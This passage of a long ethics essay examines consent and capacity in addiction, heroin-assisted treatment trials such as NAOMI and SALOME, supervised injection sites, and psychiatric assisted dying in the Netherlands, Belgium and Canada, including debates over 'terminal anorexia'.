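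Charland later moderated his position, conceding in *A Puzzling Anomaly* (2020) that suspending the presumption of capacity may have been "unhelpful rhetoric and hyperbole". He said he had meant only a small group of people with severe addiction who were also mentally ill, lived in desperate circumstances and had repeatedly been treated without success. He knew of just one study that had used a standard capacity interview with addicted people. It compared 53 people who had a substance use disorder with 50 who did not, and found no significant difference. But it did not report how severe the disorders were, so nobody had properly tested the people Charland was worried about.

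Even if Charland is right about them, it could still be right to give them heroin. Someone else would have to decide for a patient without capacity, and that person might reasonably prefer pure heroin from a clinic to whatever she can buy on the street.

The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu rejected Charland's argument altogether. In *Addiction and Autonomy* (2006), they maintained that a desire takes away autonomy only if it is irresistible, and that the desire for heroin is a strong appetite like the desire for food or sex. They also held that wanting to do something harmful is not evidence of compulsion. On their view, a sober heroin addict is competent to consent, and a service has no reason to question his request. In *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction* (2010), Savulescu wrote that poor self-control and imprudence are not diseases.

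Addicted people respond to prices, the risk of arrest and the needs of their children, so they are not simply helpless. In a Swiss trial, only a third of those offered prescribed heroin accepted it. But Foddy and Savulescu set a very high threshold for losing autonomy. A craving that someone could resist may still distort how he weighs a decision, and Charland is right that making a choice does not prove that someone can make it well.

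The addiction researchers Adrian Carter and Wayne Hall take a more practical view in *The issue of consent in research that administers drugs of addiction* (2008). They accept that impaired control raises questions about capacity. Charland counts them among his opponents, but notes that they recognise that intoxication and withdrawal can impair capacity. A researcher who accepts this would have to ask for consent when the person is neither intoxicated nor in withdrawal. The researcher would then be following what she wants at that time, which may differ from what she wants six hours later.

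### Preferences that swing

Levy (2018), in *Addiction*, suggests why people's wishes about drugs change so much. Suppose a woman has not used heroin for three months and runs into a friend she used to inject with. Through long association, seeing him triggers a surge of dopamine, which in Levy's account signals that the world is better than expected. She isn't aware of this and just thinks it would be fun to catch up. They go to a familiar bar, where there are more reminders. By the end of the evening she has decided that it has been a hard week and once won't hurt.

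The woman acts on her own judgement at each step, and she may plan intelligently to get the drug. She has control at each moment but not over time, because the reminders keep changing her judgement in a way that has little to do with her reasons. This account avoids a weakness in Charland's view, since an irresistible urge would hardly explain someone who lies to her employer, borrows money and crosses a city before she uses.

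In *Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent* (2015), Levy argued that addicted people choose against their genuine preferences only in certain circumstances, which do not arise when they decide whether to join a trial. If he is right, a service should follow the wishes a person expresses away from the drug and its reminders. His argument is a good defence of consent given at the first interview, if that takes place in an ordinary office weeks before the injections start. It is less convincing for consent in the third month, when the patient walks into a room full of syringes every morning and is unlikely to reconsider there. It also gives the wish to quit more authority than Foddy and Savulescu would, because people tend to resolve to quit when they are away from the drug.

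Krieger (2026), in *An ethical defense of safer supply*, suggests a way around much of this dispute. *Safer supply* means prescribing people the drug they are addicted to. Krieger thinks that addiction impairs the choice between using and not using, but not the choice between two sources of the same drug. Craving gives a man no reason to prefer a clinic's heroin to an equal amount from a dealer. If he picks the clinic, it is probably because he doesn't want to be poisoned or arrested. Krieger also describes a man who keeps injecting xylazine, an animal sedative that causes terrible wounds, but badly wants the wounds treated. This man still cares about keeping his arm, so addiction has not replaced his values in the way Charland thought it did.

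Timing is an exception, since an addicted person might choose a small dose now over a much larger one tomorrow. Krieger therefore wants doctors to arrange treatment so that impatience matters as little as possible. His argument works best for someone who would otherwise certainly keep buying heroin. If the patient might have stopped, the clinic has also affected whether he uses heroin.

Henden and Bærøe (2015), in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, worry about that patient. They consider a choice voluntary unless the person makes it because he has no other acceptable option. A man may find street life unbearable and, after many failures and perhaps depression, believe he could never give up heroin. He joins the trial because he sees no other option. He could have resisted the drug, but his hopelessness kept him from trying. Henden and Bærøe would assess each person's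 circumstances and beliefs instead of assuming that all addicted people can consent or that none can.

Their definition seems too broad to decide whether consent is valid. A woman with cancer may accept chemotherapy only because the alternative is death, and doctors rightly treat her consent as valid. The man's case is different if he is wrong about being unable to stop. A doctor should ask him why he thinks so and tell him about any treatment he has not tried. If he has tried every available treatment, his belief may be realistic.

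### What happened in the heroin trials

The trial that Charland had objected to went ahead in Vancouver and Montreal as the North American Opiate Medication Initiative, or NAOMI. Oviedo-Joekes and colleagues published the main results in 2009, in *Diacetylmorphine versus methadone for the treatment of opioid addiction*. Diacetylmorphine is the medical name for heroin. The participants had injected heroin for years, and at least two earlier treatments, including one with methadone, had not worked for them. The researchers randomly assigned 115 of them to inject prescribed heroin under supervision and 111 to take methadone by mouth. A smaller group received hydromorphone, a strong opioid painkiller.

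After a year, 88 per cent of the heroin group were still in treatment or off drugs, compared with 54 per cent of the methadone group. Illicit drug use or other illegal activity had fallen in 67 per cent of the heroin group and 48 per cent of the methadone group. The injections were also dangerous. Ten patients overdosed and six had seizures, but staff were there to treat them, as they would not be for someone injecting alone.

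The difference in retention is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems, because people will naturally keep coming to a clinic that gives them heroin, the patients knew which drug they were getting, and methadone had already failed all of them. The fall in street drug use and crime is better evidence, though the data came largely from patients' own reports. It shows that many people who got what they wanted from a clinic stopped doing some of the things most dangerous to themselves and others.

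The second trial, SALOME, tested whether hydromorphone would work as well as heroin. In Vancouver, 202 people who had long injected street opioids received one or the other for six months, and neither they nor the staff knew which. About four fifths of each group stayed in treatment. Participants went from using street heroin almost every day to using it a few days a month. Hydromorphone was about as effective as heroin, which mattered politically because Canadian doctors already prescribed it for pain. But every patient in SALOME received an injectable opioid, so the trial cannot show how much they would have improved without one.

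Krieger reports that randomised trials in several European countries also found supervised heroin better than methadone at keeping patients in treatment, reducing street drug use and crime, and improving health. Staff watched the injections in these trials, so the results do not show what happens when patients take the drugs home. A qualitative review of ten Canadian pilot projects found that patients' lives became more stable and that some found work or housing, but it had no comparison group. Krieger acknowledges that there is no comparable evidence for prescribing stimulants such as cocaine.

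Some NAOMI patients objected more to how the trial ended than to how they had joined it. In *Yet they failed to do so*, they describe signing consent forms and knowing it was a study, but hoping it would become permanent. One man said staff told them it would not, but "never completely extinguished that little dream". Another participant thought the researchers should not have received ethical approval without a workable plan for what came next. During the trial's first year, *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy* had questioned whether people consented freely when a study was their only legal way to get heroin. That pressure came from Canadian policy and would have been just as strong for a patient with perfect self-control.

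### Vancouver's injection site and the Supreme Court

At Insite, which opened in Vancouver in 2003, people inject drugs they bring themselves while nurses watch for overdoses. Marshall and colleagues (2011) found that after it opened, the overdose death rate fell by 35 per cent within 500 metres of the site and by 9 per cent in the rest of the city. Other changes in the neighbourhood could explain part of the difference, but one would expect this pattern if the nurses were preventing deaths.

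Insite needed an exemption from federal drug law, and in 2008 the health minister refused to extend it. The government argued that the people who injected there were in danger because they had chosen to take illegal drugs. In *Canada (Attorney General) v. PHS Community Services Society* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected this argument. The court relied on the trial judge's finding that addiction is an illness that impairs control over drug use, and on evidence that Insite saved lives without harming public safety. It ordered the minister to grant the exemption.

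The court protected a service that accepts people's present goals, partly because those people are not fully in control of their goals. Charland used much the same premise to question whether they could consent to receive heroin. The two positions are compatible, because people can have a claim to be kept alive even if they lack full capacity. But the court's reasoning offers little support for defending Insite purely out of respect for drug users' choices.

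### Letting drinkers choose the goal

Alcohol services have more experience of letting patients choose the goal of treatment. In the UK Alcohol Treatment Trial, 742 people said at the start whether they wanted to stop drinking or drink less, and just over half chose to stop. Adamson and colleagues (2010) found that those who chose abstinence did better over the next year, almost entirely because they had more days without drinking. In both groups, those who succeeded were more likely to do so in the way they had chosen.

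The study did not assign goals at random, so the people who chose abstinence may have differed in other ways that helped them. It does not show that a service should press everyone to stop, or that every goal is equally good for the patient. Adamson and colleagues recommended discussing the goal at the start and treating later changes of mind as normal. That would suit people whose preferences swing, because a clinic could help with a patient's current goal without declaring that it is what he really wants.

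### Keeping people alive without asking them to stop

The main argument for harm reduction is that it serves a wish the person certainly has and keeps other choices open. A man who injects at Insite also wants to survive, and the nurse can help him do that without judging his wish to inject. If he survives, he can still decide to quit later. A clinic can make a man safer by giving him heroin, but anorexia is much harder to treat this way, because helping a starving woman lose weight can't make her safer.

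Some people object that such services take part in wrongdoing. The philosophers Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino reply that needle exchanges and injection sites do not add to the harm that would have happened anyway. Krieger finds this implausible, because a person who sells a murderer a gun is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere. He argues instead that the patient's drug use is not immoral, so the doctor is not complicit in wrongdoing. People with severe addictions mostly use drugs to avoid unbearable withdrawal and to function, and medical heroin does far less damage than street heroin. It may not be less harmful than abstinence, so Krieger would offer it only as a last resort, after a formal diagnosis and when other treatments have failed.

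The objection that these services abandon people to their addiction is more serious. Henden and Bærøe point out that a person who regularly receives heroin has effectively given up trying to live without it, at least for the time being. With the right help, some of these people might have managed without it. A patient could stay on prescribed heroin for ten years because it is tolerable and nobody asks whether he still wants it.

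Some evidence from Insite counts against this. Wood and colleagues (2007) found that its users entered detoxification about 30 per cent more often in the year after it opened than in the year before. People who come in every day also meet nurses who can refer them for treatment. That reply depends on treatment being available, though. A city that pays for injection booths but has a two-month wait for detoxification would deserve the criticism. Doctors already treat people without insisting that they change. Krieger's example is a woman with high cholesterol whose doctor prescribes statins even though she can't keep to her diet. But statins don't make her diet harder to change, whereas a daily supply of heroin maintains the dependence.

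Harm reduction can also involve choosing among a person's present goals. The man at the clinic may want heroin today, hope to see his daughter at the weekend, and wish that he had never started. A service that responds only to his request for heroin has chosen among these wishes, much as a judge does who responds only to his wish to quit. The better services avoid this by also asking about housing, health and family. They still give priority to what he asks for first, without treating it as the only thing he cares about. Mistakes about his goals are also easier to correct than under involuntary commitment, because he can leave.

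### Neighbours, and the retreat since 2024

These services can also harm people who don't use them. Neighbours may find more needles and more drug dealing on the street where a site opens, even if public injecting falls across the city. *Making the case for supervised injection services* claims that such sites benefit public order, and the Supreme Court found no evidence that Insite had harmed public safety, but a badly run site beside a school might not have the same result. Patients with take-home prescriptions may sell their tablets to buy something stronger, and someone who has never been addicted may end up taking them. Supervised doses largely prevent this, but patients have to attend up to three times a day, which makes it hard to hold a job. In *Accessible Care*, Oviedo-Joekes describes how some Canadian patients were able to take injectable doses home during the pandemic.

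Several governments have since become less willing to accept these drawbacks. In December 2024, Ontario passed a law banning supervised consumption sites within 200 metres of schools and child care centres. The law affected ten sites, most of which became hubs offering treatment and housing but no supervised drug use. British Columbia had gone furthest in prescribing alternatives to street drugs, but in February 2025 it announced that patients would generally have to take them in front of a health worker, because some patients were reselling them. It also did not renew its three-year trial of decriminalising possession of small amounts of drugs, which ended in January 2026.

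In July 2025, US President Trump signed an executive order that promoted civil commitment and directed officials to stop certain federal grants from funding harm reduction or "safe consumption" that only facilitates illegal drug use. Two supervised sites had opened in New York in 2021, and one opened in Providence, Rhode Island, in early 2025. They operate with local or state approval, but running premises for drug use is still a federal crime.

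The United Kingdom moved slightly the other way when its first official supervised site, the Thistle, opened in Glasgow in January 2025. Scotland's chief prosecutor had said that prosecuting people for possessing drugs there would not be in the public interest. The UK government did not change the law to allow other sites. British doctors with a special licence can prescribe heroin for addiction, but few patients receive it. Krieger, writing in July 2026, found that safer supply remained rare and that leading harm reduction organisations did not explicitly endorse it, although the trial evidence for supervised heroin is stronger than any found for involuntary commitment.

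## Assisted dying requested because of depression

A depressed woman who asks a doctor to help her die is asking for something irreversible, whereas a man who injects drugs at a supervised site can still decide to quit later. Her request also differs from most of the earlier cases, in which patients refused something that other people wanted to impose on them. She is asking a doctor to act, and the people who turn her down say that her wish to die comes from the depression.

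Refusing a depressed patient's request for assisted dying needs less justification than force-feeding a patient with anorexia, because refusal doesn't require restraining anyone. But the depressed patient may then live for decades in a state she finds unbearable, or kill herself alone.

The Netherlands and Belgium have the longest experience with requests for assisted dying because of depression. In both countries, *euthanasia* means that a doctor ends a patient's life at the patient's request, usually by injection. Dutch officials also use the word for assisted suicide, in which the patient takes the drug herself.

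### Dutch law since the Chabot ruling

In 1991 the Dutch psychiatrist Boudewijn Chabot gave lethal drugs to a 50-year-old woman who had no physical illness. Her marriage had broken down, one of her sons had killed himself and the other had died of cancer. She turned down treatment for her grief. Chabot consulted several colleagues, but none of them examined her.

The Dutch Supreme Court ruled on Chabot's case in June 1994. Dutch courts already accepted that a doctor might have to choose between preserving life and relieving suffering, and had excused some doctors who ended a life to relieve suffering. The Supreme Court held that this defence could also apply when the suffering was mental and the patient was not dying. But in such cases it required exceptional caution and an in-person examination by an independent doctor. It found Chabot guilty because no independent doctor had examined his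 patient, though it imposed no punishment. It also held that suffering is not, in principle, hopeless if the patient freely refuses a realistic way of relieving it.

An Act that took effect in 2002 turned the case law into a statute. Ending a life on request is still a crime in the Netherlands unless the doctor reports the death and meets six *due-care criteria*. According to the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Annual Report* for 2023, the doctor must:

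- be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered
- be satisfied that the suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement
- inform the patient about their situation and prognosis
- conclude, together with the patient, that there is no reasonable alternative
- consult at least one independent doctor, who sees the patient and gives a written opinion
- carry out the procedure with due medical care.

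If the suffering comes from a psychiatric disorder, the doctor must also get a psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient is competent to make the request, whether she might improve, and whether there is an alternative. The psychiatrist can either serve as the usual independent doctor or be consulted in addition to one. The opinion is meant to inform the doctor's decision and make the doctor think critically about it, so it is not a veto.

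The rule about refused treatment has become more flexible since 1994. A patient who refuses a reasonable alternative still does not qualify, but the committees say she need not try every conceivable treatment. The outcome often depends on which treatments count as reasonable for someone who has already tried many.

A committee of a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist reviews each case after the patient has died. When it assesses the request, the suffering and the alternatives, it checks only whether the doctor could reasonably have reached her conclusion. In 2023 the committees found that three doctors had not been cautious enough with patients who had psychiatric disorders. Two of these patients had only a psychiatric disorder, and the third also had a physical illness. Such findings may make other doctors more careful, but they can't protect the patients whose cases were reviewed.

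### Three years of figures

The committees count deaths that doctors have reported. NL Times' *10,341 euthanasia deaths last year, up 3.8%; Fifth fewer mental health-related requests* (2026) described a fall in requests, but its figures were for deaths.

| Year | All reported deaths | Mainly psychiatric suffering | Of these, under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9,068 | 138 | 22 or fewer |
| 2024 | 9,958 | 219 | 30 |
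| 2025 | 10,341 | 174 | 19 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 match the committees' reports, including Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Jaarverslag 2024*. The health minister, Hermans (2026), gave the psychiatric figures for 2025 in a letter to parliament. Psychiatric cases made up about 2 per cent of all euthanasia deaths in each year. In 2024 the committees also counted separately, for the first time, deaths in which psychiatric and physical conditions together led to the request. There were 90.

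The 2023 figure for young people is uncertain. In *Levensbeëindiging*, a letter to parliament, the responsible state secretary put the number under 30 at 22 (Karremans, 2025), but the English version of the committees' report gives 22 as the number of patients aged 18 to 40. If the report is right, the rise among people under 30 in 2024 was probably steeper than the government's figures suggest.

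In *Psychiatric Euthanasia in the Netherlands* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Jim van Os and two other psychiatrists warned that the threshold for granting a request had fallen although the law had not changed. They reported that psychiatric euthanasia deaths among people under 30 rose from 5 in 2020 to 30 in 2024. They wrote that a few doctors handled many of the cases, that patients could shop around for a willing one, and that media coverage led other young people to apply. They singled out Menno Oosterhoff, a retired psychiatrist who performed euthanasia on 12 psychiatric patients in 11 months, at least one of them a minor, and who called such patients "mentally terminal". DutchNews' *Euthanasia cases rise 10%, more psychiatric-related deaths* (2025) mentions a "war of words" between psychiatrists over the case of a 17-year-old girl.

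The official figures seem to conflict with some of this. In 2024, 26 doctors carried out the 30 procedures on young people, and in 2025, 17 doctors carried out 19, so a few doctors did not perform most of them. A few could still have had a large influence by assessing patients or appearing on television. Deaths among people under 30 also fell by more than a third in 2025. One year's fall doesn't show that the critics were wrong about the previous five years. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie declined to speculate about the causes, saying that the changes could be pure chance.

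Most young Dutch people who request euthanasia because of a psychiatric disorder do not die by it. In *Requests for Medical Assistance in Dying by Young Dutch People With Psychiatric Disorders*, Schweren and colleagues (2025) examined 397 applications from people under 24 to the Euthanasia Expertise Centre, which takes on requests that a patient's own doctor finds too complex or will not grant. Patients withdrew 47 per cent of the applications and the centre rejected 45 per cent. Twelve applicants, or 3 per cent, died by euthanasia, and 17 died by suicide before the process was over. Critics can cite the withdrawals as evidence that nearly half of these young people changed their minds, while supporters can reply that the centre is cautious and that some applicants will die by suicide whatever it decides.

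Poor care may also lead some people to apply. A parliamentary memorandum (Officiële bekendmakingen) described a depleted mental health service with nearly 100,000 patients on its waiting lists. It also said that each wave of publicity had brought more requests to the centre. Researchers were due to report in June 2026 on the causes of the rise, according to a government letter (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

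### Zoraya ter Beek

Zoraya ter Beek died by euthanasia in May 2024, aged 29. She had chronic depression, anxiety, trauma, a personality disorder and a diagnosis of autism. Shortly before her death, she told The Guardian that her problems had begun in early childhood. When she met her partner, she thought the safety he offered would heal her, but she continued to harm herself and feel suicidal.

Over about ten years, ter Beek tried talking therapies, medication and more than 30 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy. She said she had begun treatment expecting to get better but lost hope as it went on. Her last electroconvulsive session was in August 2020. That December, after some months of accepting that nothing was left to try, she applied for euthanasia. She had considered suicide, but she had seen what a school friend's violent suicide did to the friend's family.

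The process took three and a half years. She waited a long time for an assessment because few doctors were willing to take part. A team then assessed her, another doctor gave a second opinion, and an independent doctor reviewed the decision. She said she felt guilt and fear but never hesitated. After an article about her spread around the world in April 2024, strangers sent her so many messages urging her to try a diet, drug or religion that she left social media.

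The long wait is good evidence that her wish was stable. If it had come from one bad month, she would probably have withdrawn her request, as many applicants do. But chronic depression can also keep a wish stable. She may have lost hope because she had learned from ten years of failed treatment what her prospects were, or because the illness distorted how she judged them. As with Patricia, nobody could settle this by asking what she had wanted before she became ill.

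### What researchers found in the case files

In *Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide of Patients With Psychiatric Disorders in the Netherlands 2011 to 2014* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Kim and two colleagues studied the Dutch committees' published summaries of 66 deaths. Seventy per cent of the patients were women, and depression was the main problem in 55 per cent of cases. About half had personality disorders, and the summaries described 56 per cent as lonely or socially isolated.

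Of the 66 patients, 56 per cent had refused at least some recommended treatment. The doctors who advised on the cases disagreed with one another in 24 per cent of them, and 11 per cent of cases had no independent psychiatric opinion. Doctors had at some point turned down 21 of the patients. In three of those cases the doctor later agreed, and the other 18 patients found a new doctor. The committees faulted only one of the 66 cases.

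These numbers show that, in practice, refusing treatment did not disqualify a patient and one sceptical doctor could not stop the process. They don't show that the doctors who granted the requests were wrong. Someone who has been through eight treatments may have good reason to refuse a ninth, and a patient whose first doctor objects to euthanasia on principle has to look for another. The summaries also left out everyone whose request failed, so they cannot show how often cautious doctors turned patients down.

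*Capacity Evaluations of Psychiatric Patients Requesting Assisted Death in the Netherlands* (2016), by Doernberg, Peteet and Kim, examined how the same summaries dealt with competence. More than half gave only an overall verdict, without explaining how the patient had understood or reasoned about the decision. In 12 per cent of the cases, doctors disagreed about whether the patient was competent. Doctors may have assessed patients more carefully than the summaries show, but an outsider could not check from them whether depression had distorted a request.

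The main Belgian study followed people from the time they applied for euthanasia. Belgium's euthanasia law also dates from 2002 and requires a serious, incurable disorder and constant, unbearable suffering that nobody can relieve. If the patient is not expected to die soon, the doctor must consult two colleagues, one of them a psychiatrist or a specialist in the disorder, and wait at least a month. According to health.belgium.be, 74 of the 4,486 deaths by euthanasia in 2025 were psychiatric cases, or 1.6 per cent.

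*Euthanasia Requests, Procedures and Outcomes for 100 Belgian Patients Suffering From Psychiatric Disorders* (2015), by the psychiatrist Lieve Thienpont and colleagues, describes 100 psychiatric patients who requested euthanasia between 2007 and 2011. Fifty-eight had depression and 50 had a personality disorder, and many had both. Doctors accepted 48 requests, and 35 of these patients died by euthanasia. Eight others postponed or cancelled the procedure because knowing that they could die gave them enough peace of mind to go on living. By the end of 2012, six patients had killed themselves and 57 were still alive, most of whom had put their requests on hold.

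Supporters of psychiatric euthanasia often cite the eight, since they might have killed themselves if a psychiatrist had dismissed their requests. But doctors had judged that nothing could relieve these patients' suffering, and then the approval relieved it enough for them to go on living. Either the doctors had been wrong or they had overlooked something that helped. Some of the 35 who died might also have found a reason to wait, but no study could establish whether they would have. Thienpont had seen all 100 patients in her own practice, so the study is better evidence of how one psychiatrist worked than of practice in Belgium as a whole.

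### The trial over Tine Nys's death

Tine Nys, 38, died by euthanasia in Belgium in April 2010. She had a long psychiatric history, and doctors had diagnosed her with autism about two months before her death. Her sisters said that she was distressed about a failed relationship, that nobody had tried to treat her for autism, and that her condition was not incurable. They also said that the procedure was clumsy and that the doctor asked her father to hold the needle in place.

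In January 2020 three doctors went on trial in Ghent for murder by poisoning. They were the doctor who gave the injection, Nys's former family doctor, and Thienpont, who had given a psychiatric opinion. It was the first such trial since Belgium legalised euthanasia. The jury acquitted all three.

The acquittals mean that the prosecution did not prove a crime, which does not establish that Nys could not have recovered. The case also showed that the criminal law was a crude safeguard, because a doctor who had missed a formality could face the same charge as one who had killed a patient who never qualified. In 2022 Belgium's Constitutional Court held that treating the two alike was unconstitutional.

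In *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found a weakness in Belgium's ordinary system for reviewing euthanasia. The case concerned a woman who had been depressed for about 40 years. The court found that neither the Belgian law nor her euthanasia had violated her right to life. But it also found that the review after her death was not independent, because the doctor who had ended her life sat on the commission that approved the case, and that the criminal investigation had taken too long.

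### Is a settled wish to die the patient's own?

People who would refuse such requests can use the argument from pathological values and say that a wish based on hopelessness comes from the illness. In *Caring About Risks* (1997), Carl Elliott argued that severely depressed people may understand a danger but not care what happens to them. As with anorexia, a standard capacity interview could miss this.

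Udo Schuklenk and Suzanne van de Vathorst took the opposite view in *Treatment-Resistant Major Depressive Disorder and Assisted Dying* (2015). They argued that many people with depression are competent, and that a competent patient is the right person to judge whether her life is worth living. On this view, her judgement is still her own even if an illness led her to it. Cancer also leads people to want to die, and their decisions are still regarded as their own.

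The comparison with cancer is limited because depression often changes how a patient judges her own future, while a lung tumour usually does not. In *The Effect of Depression Treatment on Elderly Patients' Preferences for Life-Sustaining Medical Therapy* (1994), Ganzini and colleagues asked 43 depressed patients which treatments they would want if they became physically ill, and asked again after treating the depression. Most of those who recovered gave much the same answers as before. The ones who now wanted more treatment had been the most depressed and hopeless at the start. These patients were choosing treatments for hypothetical illnesses, not asking to die, but the study suggests that depression distorts some people's choices a great deal and others' hardly at all.

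A hopeless person's reasons for wanting to die may include factual claims and judgments about what is worth enduring. Suppose a retired teacher says that her daughters would be better off without her and that no treatment can work. Her psychiatrist can check these claims against how her daughters behave and which treatments she has tried. If the claims are plainly false and she holds on to them whatever anyone tells her, her wish to die rests on a distortion, whether people find their true selves or make them. Now suppose she says that she has a one in ten chance of recovering, and that this chance is not worth another ten years like the last ten. If her psychiatrist agrees about the odds, she has made no factual mistake. The psychiatrist might still suspect that a healthy woman would accept those odds, but a healthy woman would not have to live through those ten years.

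The second kind of statement could still be a symptom, in the way Elliott described. The psychiatrist could look for signs of this by asking whether the teacher still cares about anything else, such as who will look after her dog or how her daughters will take the news. Ter Beek worried about the people she would leave behind, which is some evidence that the depression had not wiped out her concerns, but weaker evidence that she still cared about herself.

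### Can anyone know that depression will not improve?

*Irremediability* is the judgement that an illness or its suffering will not improve with any acceptable treatment. The best-known figures on recovery come from the American STAR\*D study, which gave outpatients with depression up to four treatments in turn. Rush and colleagues (2006) reported that 37 per cent became almost free of symptoms at the first step, as did 31 per cent of those who tried the second, 14 per cent at the third and 13 per cent at the fourth. They estimated that 67 per cent would recover overall if nobody dropped out. Pigott and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data according to the study's original plan and put the total at 35 per cent.

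Both sides can use these figures. After two treatments have failed, a patient has a fairly poor chance of recovering with each of the next two, and the people who needed more steps to recover also relapsed more often. But some patients still recovered at each step. STAR\*D did not offer electroconvulsive therapy, and some people recover years later for reasons that treatment trials don't record.

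An average also doesn't show which patients will recover. Nicolini and colleagues (2022), in *Irremediability in Psychiatric Euthanasia*, reviewed the evidence on treatment-resistant depression and concluded that clinicians cannot accurately predict whether a particular patient will recover in the long run. They argued that if the law requires an objective finding that the patient will not recover, no doctor can make it.

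Suppose that ten of 100 patients with equally long histories would recover within five years, but nobody can tell which ten. A doctor who granted every request would end ten lives that would have become good again, while refusing every request would leave 90 people suffering. Better prediction would reduce this conflict, but for now someone has to decide which mistake is worse. Supporters say the patient should decide, because she bears the consequences of either mistake. This seems right if she understands the odds and they really are that poor. The argument is much less persuasive for a 22-year-old, whose chances are harder to estimate and who has far more to lose.

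Defenders also point out that doctors are often wrong about physical illness. During the English debate on assisted dying, the MP and surgeon Zubir Ahmed said of judging whether someone has six months to live, "I am as often wrong as I am right" (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*). He was arguing against the bill, but his remark also shows that forecasts are uncertain outside psychiatry too. But a patient can lose 40 years of life because of a wrong forecast about depression, far more than the months usually lost when the forecast is about advanced cancer.

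Blikshavn, Husum and Magelssen (2017) argue in *Four Reasons Why Assisted Dying Should Not Be Offered for Depression* that if a psychiatrist agrees that a patient's case is hopeless, the patient may stop trying to get better, which may make the forecast come true. Thienpont's eight patients are some evidence against this, because having their requests to die approved helped them to go on living. Both effects are probably real, and a psychiatrist would have to guess which one a given patient would experience.

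A shortage of care can make an illness look incurable, as with LV, whose bed nobody had agreed to pay for. A depressed patient may have no reasonable alternative to assisted dying only because the treatment that might help has a two-year waiting list.

### Canada's exclusion, and whether it discriminates

Canada has decided against allowing such requests for now. In 2021 it extended medical assistance in dying (MAID) to people who were not close to a natural death, but excluded those whose only condition was a mental illness, at first for two years. Parliament then postponed the end of this exclusion by a year in 2023 and by three more in 2024, according to *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion* (MAiD in Canada, Magennis and Carlson, 2026).

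In June 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended excluding these patients from assisted dying indefinitely, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa should ‘indefinitely exclude’ people with mental illness from MAID* (2026). Three senators on the committee, Moodie, Wallin and Wells, dissented. In their *Dissenting Report* (2026), they called the committee's process highly irregular and its evidence poor, and wanted the government to ask the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

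The government sided with the committee. CityNews' *Liberals set to table bill restricting access to MAID* (2026) reports that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, cited the lack of medical consensus about whether some mental illnesses are irremediable. He also worried that people who could not get mental health care might turn to MAID instead. The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026) reports that MPs voted 225 to 89 in November 2026 to send his bill, C-41, to a committee for study. Unless both houses pass it before 17 March 2027, people whose only condition is a mental illness will become eligible on that date.

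Schuklenk and van de Vathorst call such exclusions unfair discrimination, and the charge is somewhat persuasive in Canada. Someone with chronic pain can qualify there even though she may live for decades and her doctors can't be certain that she won't improve. If uncertainty is the reason for turning people away, it should count against her too. It would be fairer to base eligibility on how confident doctors can be that each patient won't improve, whatever the diagnosis.

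The law professor Trudo Lemmens, quoted in Western Standard's *Fraser says MAiD 'never meant' for mental illness, law should reflect that*, replies that nobody can make this prediction for an individual with a mental illness. If he is right, assessing each patient would only appear precise, and a general exclusion would be more honest. Disability groups also accuse the other side of discrimination. In 2024 a United Nations committee on disability rights urged the Netherlands to reconsider its practice because vulnerable people had too little protection. On this view, it is discriminatory to offer death to a suicidal person with a psychiatric diagnosis when any other suicidal person would get help to stay alive.

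The exclusion may also affect people who have a physical illness. Jocelyn Downie, another law professor, gives the example of a patient with Parkinson's disease whose intolerable suffering comes from severe bipolar disorder. She thinks such a patient qualifies today if an assessor considers both conditions together, and expects that under the new law clinicians will turn some eligible people away for fear of getting it wrong. Fraser told reporters that the law was never meant to include that patient. The exclusion in his bill also covers physical symptoms that arise solely from a mental illness, according to Western Standard's *Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access*. That could matter for anorexia, a mental disorder that can kill through its physical effects.

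### "Terminal anorexia"

In *Terminal Anorexia Nervosa* (2022), the American physician Jennifer Gaudiani and two colleagues proposed that some patients with anorexia are dying of it, in the sense in which people die of cancer. They described three patients in their thirties who had died after long illnesses, two of whom had obtained prescriptions for lethal drugs. One of these two, Alyssa Bogetz, was a co-author and had wanted her story told. A patient would count as terminal if she:

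- had a diagnosis of anorexia nervosa
- was at least 30
- had persistently engaged in high-quality treatment by a range of specialists
- had capacity and said clearly and consistently that more treatment would be futile, that she had chosen to stop trying to prolong her life, and that she accepted she would die.

The aim was partly to get such patients palliative care without resistance. The label also matters legally, because American states that allow assisted dying restrict it to people expected to die within six months.

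The last condition is odd for a diagnosis. A patient with terminal cancer will die whether or not she accepts it, but under this proposal a woman of 35 with anorexia would become terminal when she decided to stop treatment, and might cease to be terminal if she agreed to eat. Her doctors would be describing her decision as a fact about her disease. If she stopped treatment because she feared gaining weight, a symptom of her illness would in effect be the grounds for calling it incurable.

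Angela Guarda, who led the Johns Hopkins study of perceived coercion, and three colleagues replied in *Terminal Anorexia Nervosa Is a Dangerous Term* (2022) that nobody can reliably define terminal anorexia, and that patients who hear the term may give up. Long-term research supports their caution. In *Recovery From Anorexia Nervosa and Bulimia Nervosa at 22-Year Follow-up*, Eddy and colleagues (2017) found that 31 per cent of the women with anorexia had recovered after about nine years and 63 per cent after about 22. Many of the women who were still ill at nine years therefore recovered later. But all of these women had sought treatment, and probably few were as ill as Gaudiani's patients, whose chances of recovery must have been lower.

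Gaudiani's proposal addresses a real need, because some patients die of anorexia after years of treatment and should not have to spend their last weeks under restraint. But doctors can already stop forcing treatment without declaring an illness terminal. An English judge made this decision for FF, and her clinician went on offering her care. FF could still have accepted that care if she had changed her mind, which a patient who has taken lethal drugs cannot do.

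### Anorexia and the English assisted dying bill

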